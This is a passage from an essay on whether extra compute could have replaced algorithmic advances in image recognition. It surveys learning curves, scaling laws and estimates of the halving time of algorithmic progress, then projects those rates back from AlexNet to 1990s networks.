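Data would have been the greater obstacle. Bachmann and colleagues calculated that an MLP uses extra compute best when most of it goes into more examples, with the number of examples growing as compute to the power 0.65. Language models do best when examples and parameters grow equally fast. By the rule for MLPs, an MLP would need roughly 30 to 70 million labelled photographs to match what AlexNet learned from 1.2 million.

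## Estimates of how far compute can replace better algorithms

The reruns of old networks cover only a few tasks and designs, so they don't show how much compute a 1990s method would have needed to match AlexNet. Another approach is to measure how a network's error falls with more data or compute, then extend the curve. LeCun's colleagues at AT&T were already doing this in 1993.

### Learning curves in 1993

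In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) explained that they had more designs than they had computing time to test. Training just a few on all their digits might have used up all of that time. They therefore trained each design on small samples and predicted its performance on the full set.

They assumed that the error on new examples falls, and the error on the training examples rises, towards a common value $a$. For a training set of $l$ examples,

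$$E_{\text{test}} = a + \frac{b}{l^{\alpha}}, \qquad E_{\text{train}} = a - \frac{b}{l^{\alpha}}$$

The two errors add up to $2a$ and differ by $2b/l^{\alpha}$. On logarithmic axes, the sum is a flat line and the difference is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$. A few training runs that use little compute are therefore enough to estimate $a$, $b$ and $\alpha$.

The group used this method to decide whether to spend three weeks training an enlarged LeNet on 60,000 digits. They predicted from three smaller runs that its error would be less than half the old network's. They trained it, and the result was close to the prediction. The method is firmer evidence of scarce compute than most later recollections, because the group developed it at the time to cope with the shortage.

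Cortes and colleagues also warned that the best design on a small training set may not be the best on a large one. In their example, the best of three classifiers at 10,000 examples is no longer the best above 15,000. They found that harder tasks had a higher final error $a$ and a smaller exponent $\alpha$, so networks improved more slowly and ended up worse. A LeNet trained on photographs would probably have improved more slowly than one trained on digits.

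### Scaling laws and a worked example

Cortes and colleagues expected from theory that error would fall as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent between 0.5 and 1, but later networks improved much more slowly. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of GPU time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and found exponents between 0.07 and 0.35.

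Researchers call such a relationship a scaling law. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss of their language models fell as compute to the power −0.05. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text.

Suppose that a 1990s network followed a law of this kind. Its reducible error, meaning the part above the floor $a$, would shrink by

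$$\frac{R_{\text{after}}}{R_{\text{before}}} = \left(\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}\right)^{-\alpha}$$

AlexNet used 5.3 orders of magnitude more training compute than LeNet-5. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, that increase would leave $10^{-0.05 \times 5.3}$, or 54%, of the reducible error. With an exponent of 0.1, it would leave 30%.

| Exponent | Error left after 100 times more compute | After LeNet-5's gap (5.3 orders) | After the 1989 zip-code reader's gap (6.9 orders) | Extra compute needed to halve the error |
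|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 79% | 54% | 45% | 1 million times |
| 0.1 | 63% | 30% | 20% | 1,000 times |
| 0.15 | 50% | 16% | 9% | 100 times |

Nobody has measured the exponent for a 1990s convolutional network on photographs, because nobody has trained a series of them at increasing sizes. The closest evidence from the period is the 1998 Berkeley speech results, which imply an exponent between 0.07 and 0.08, but only over a 16-fold range of compute and on a different task.

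The most important assumption in this example is that the training data grow with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns when only the network or only the data set grew. The amount of data needed depends on the kind of network. Their rule for language models is that data should grow as compute to the power 0.27, which would raise LeNet-5's 60,000 examples to 1.6 million at AlexNet's compute. Later work on language models found that data and parameters should grow equally fast, which gives 27 million. Bachmann and colleagues' rule for networks without convolution gives about 170 million. Even the lowest of these figures is far more than any labelled image collection of the 1990s held.

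The example also assumes that the network starts on the straight part of the curve. Hestness and colleagues found that networks with too little data do hardly better than guessing, and that their error follows a power law only once they have more data. A network of LeNet-5's size, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, might start in the guessing region. Extra compute would then help little at first and more later.

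### How much compute better algorithms saved after 2012

Scaling laws describe how one method's performance changes with size. To compare methods, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute an old method would need to match a new one. If the old method needs ten times as much compute to reach the same accuracy, the new method's gain is ten.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much less compute AlexNet's successors needed to match its accuracy. They retrained well-known networks from 2012 to 2019 on ImageNet and counted the operations each used before the correct label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of photographs, the accuracy they had measured for AlexNet. The most efficient network of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it took 22 times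 fewer passes through the photographs and half as much arithmetic per pass. Over the period, the compute required halved about every 16 months.

The factor of 44 depends on how the comparison was made. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the step size shrank during training for every network except AlexNet, which often made the newer ones look two to four times more efficient. But they did little other tuning of the newer networks for this target, and their copy of AlexNet probably had better starting weights than the original. They thought 44 was more likely too low than too high.

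Instead of retraining networks, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results, extending an earlier collection of 124 networks. They treated accuracy $P$ as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for data:

$$P = \sigma(C)\,\sigma(D), \qquad C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}}(\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \log(\text{compute})$$

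where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. $D$ has the same form, with the number of training images in place of compute. The year term stands for better algorithms, since it covers any improvement that extra compute does not explain.

"Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision" estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Its exponent for compute was 0.154, close to the value in the bottom row of the table above. Better algorithms had no clear effect on the amount of data needed. If that was also true before 2012, they would not have made up for the small image collections of the 1990s.

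Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how much algorithms, compute and data each contributed to higher accuracy. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, a much deeper network published in 2015, they attributed 65% of the improvement to algorithms and 35% to compute. For the largest network in their comparison, the shares were 42% for algorithms, 44% for compute and 15% for data.

The estimated halving time depends heavily on the target accuracy. In their model, the compute needed to reach 60%, roughly AlexNet's level, halves every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halves in less than one month. Early networks can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, but they might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one. Even the 7.7-month estimate is about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

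### Gains that grow with compute

A single compute-equivalent gain is useful only if it stays roughly the same at every scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether it does for language models. They started from an estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

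They first took a small transformer and removed its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The reducible loss fell as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for transformers, so the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. The compute-equivalent gain is then a function of the compute $C$ that the old method uses:

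$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the gain. Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a 3,360-fold total gain from all the changes they considered. Changes whose benefit depends on the amount of compute accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Extended to smaller budgets, the curves cross at roughly 10¹³ FLOP, a few times LeNet-5's total. The transformer would have had no advantage at that point, although it is far below the range of the experiments.

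If gains depend on scale, the contributions of compute and algorithms don't simply add up. Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well at LeNet-5's compute and improve with the two exponents above. With AlexNet's compute, the old method would have 44% of its reducible error left and the new one 32%. To match the new method at that scale, the old one would need over 100 times more compute. If a researcher switches methods first, the switch brings no benefit, and extra compute then removes 68% of the original reducible error. In the opposite order, compute removes 56% and the new method another 12%. The new method's share of the improvement is therefore zero or about a sixth, depending on the order. Erdil and Besiroglu averaged over all possible orders, which divides the credit fairly but does not show what a researcher in 1998 would have noticed.

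Hestness and colleagues reported that better designs lower the whole error curve without making it steeper, which would keep the gain the same at every scale. This is partly compatible with the findings of Gundlach and colleagues, since most of the changes they tested also left the slope almost unchanged. The methods that separate LeNet-5 from AlexNet could give either a constant gain or one that grows with scale. The results for rectified units suggest a growing gain, though depth may matter more here than compute.

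### Replies to the scale argument

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if a switch of method is worth ten times as much at 2025's compute as at 2018's, a study of published models will find a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years even if nobody invented anything. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that this probably explains part of the measured progress, but notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP and were extrapolated to 10²³. The result is fragile, since the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25%.

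Better data are a rival explanation for the improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han ran small-scale tests of training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They attributed more of the improvement to the data than to changes in the models, but cautioned against concluding that work on the models had mattered much less.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures to put the algorithmic gain from 2017 to 2025 at 21,400-fold with growing compute, but only 155-fold for someone limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. It also argues that large experiments make good methods easier to recognise, because even a clumsy version of a method will clearly win if its advantage is big enough.

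*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If they had faced a lasting limit on compute, they might have found methods that do well on small machines. The neural networks of the 1990s may therefore have been better adapted to their computers than a comparison at AlexNet's scale implies.

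### Projecting the rates back to 1990

The table shows how many times AlexNet's compute an older method would have needed to match AlexNet, if the rates of algorithmic progress measured after 2012 had also held in the two decades before.

| Halving time | Source of the rate | Methods of 1998 | Methods of 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months | Hernandez and Brown | 1,400 | 93,000 |
| 9 months | Erdil and Besiroglu, central estimate | 420,000 | 700 million |
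| 25 months | Erdil and Besiroglu, slow end | 100 | 1,500 |
| 4 months | Erdil and Besiroglu, fast end | 4 trillion | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

If the compute needed halves every nine months, matching AlexNet with 1990 methods would take about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the largest known training run as of mid-2026. But the confidence interval for that rate alone allows anything from 1,500 times AlexNet's compute to far more than any known training run has used.

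There are reasons to think that progress was steady or even faster before 2012. Hernandez and Brown cited a benchmark in which programs for solving mixed-integer optimisation problems doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years on the same hardware, though the benchmark was by the head of a company that sells such a program. They also argued that progress is often fastest before a new ability first appears. They believed that AlexNet had greatly reduced the compute needed for its level of accuracy, but did not estimate by how much. They considered asking what an excellent team from 2012 could have done with far more compute, but concluded that nobody could observe this.

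The reasons against projecting the rates back are stronger. Far more people and money went into neural networks after 2012, and Hernandez and Brown thought the extra investment was probably important in keeping up the pace. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because their data were too sparse to detect changes, and warned against using their model far outside the range of those data.

If the gains from better algorithms depend on scale, the slower growth of compute before 2010 would have slowed measured progress. Training compute for notable systems grew about 1.5-fold a year before 2010 and 4.1-fold a year after. By the formula for LSTMs and transformers, the gain from a single change of method would grow by 12% a year at the earlier rate and 48% at the later one.

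The statistical estimates may be too high even for the years they cover. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) made a first estimate that such studies overstate the rate of progress for language models about ninefold. This would happen if developers with better methods tended to train on less data, because the studies would then underestimate the value of extra data and attribute too much of the progress to algorithms. If the same correction applied to Erdil and Besiroglu's result, the halving time would be nearly seven years and the figure for 1998 would fall from 420,000 to about 4. More recent work has not settled whether scale affects these estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that gains are the same at every scale and, for lack of data, leaves the question to future research.

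The experiments with older parts also provide a check on the projection. Given AlexNet's compute and data, Erdil and Besiroglu's fitted model predicts an accuracy of 61% for 2012, close to the real figure, but only 17% for 1998. Mishkin and colleagues' tests suggest that an AlexNet with older parts would have reached perhaps 49%. That version kept dropout and carefully scaled starting weights, but those two would have to add 32 percentage points to explain the difference. The rate measured after 2012 therefore probably overstates how much image recognition methods improved between 1998 and 2012.

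### Methods that stop improving

Any conversion of better algorithms into extra compute breaks down if the old method stops improving before it reaches the target. Suppose that a method has an error of $E_0$ at AlexNet's compute and that extra compute reduces it towards a floor $a$. To reach a target error $E^*$, it needs

$$k = \left(\frac{E_0 - a}{E^* - a}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

times AlexNet's compute. As the floor approaches the target, $k$ grows without limit. If the floor is above the target, no finite amount of compute is enough.

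For example, the old-fashioned AlexNet has an estimated error of 51%, which would have to fall to 40.7% to match AlexNet.

| Floor | Extra compute at an exponent of 0.1 | Extra compute at an exponent of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 times | 90 times |
| 20% | 60 times | 3,000 times |
| 30% | 850 times | 700,000 times |
| 40% | 10¹² times | 10²⁴ times |
| 41% | impossible | impossible |

The unknown floor matters far more than the unknown exponent. The floor is hard to detect from measurements of small networks, because a curve still far above its floor looks much like one falling toward zero.

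Some error floors have little to do with the method. Hestness and colleagues found that a translation network of fixed size levelled off as its training set grew, but larger networks kept improving. This kind of floor disappears once researchers have enough compute to train a bigger network, as the compute-bottleneck thesis predicts. Other floors come from the data. Mishkin and colleagues' widest networks had almost stopped improving on the same set of photographs, even with the newer methods.

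A method can also have flaws that neither a larger network nor more data will fix. In the same tests, a network with NETtalk's logistic units never improved on its starting error, and longer training would probably not have helped. LeNet-5's tanh units did learn, so its design may not have had such an absolute limit. But without dropout or a good substitute, a much larger LeNet would have overfitted ImageNet's photographs, and its error might have levelled off above AlexNet's. Matching AlexNet would then have required more labelled photographs or some of AlexNet's methods, as well as more compute.
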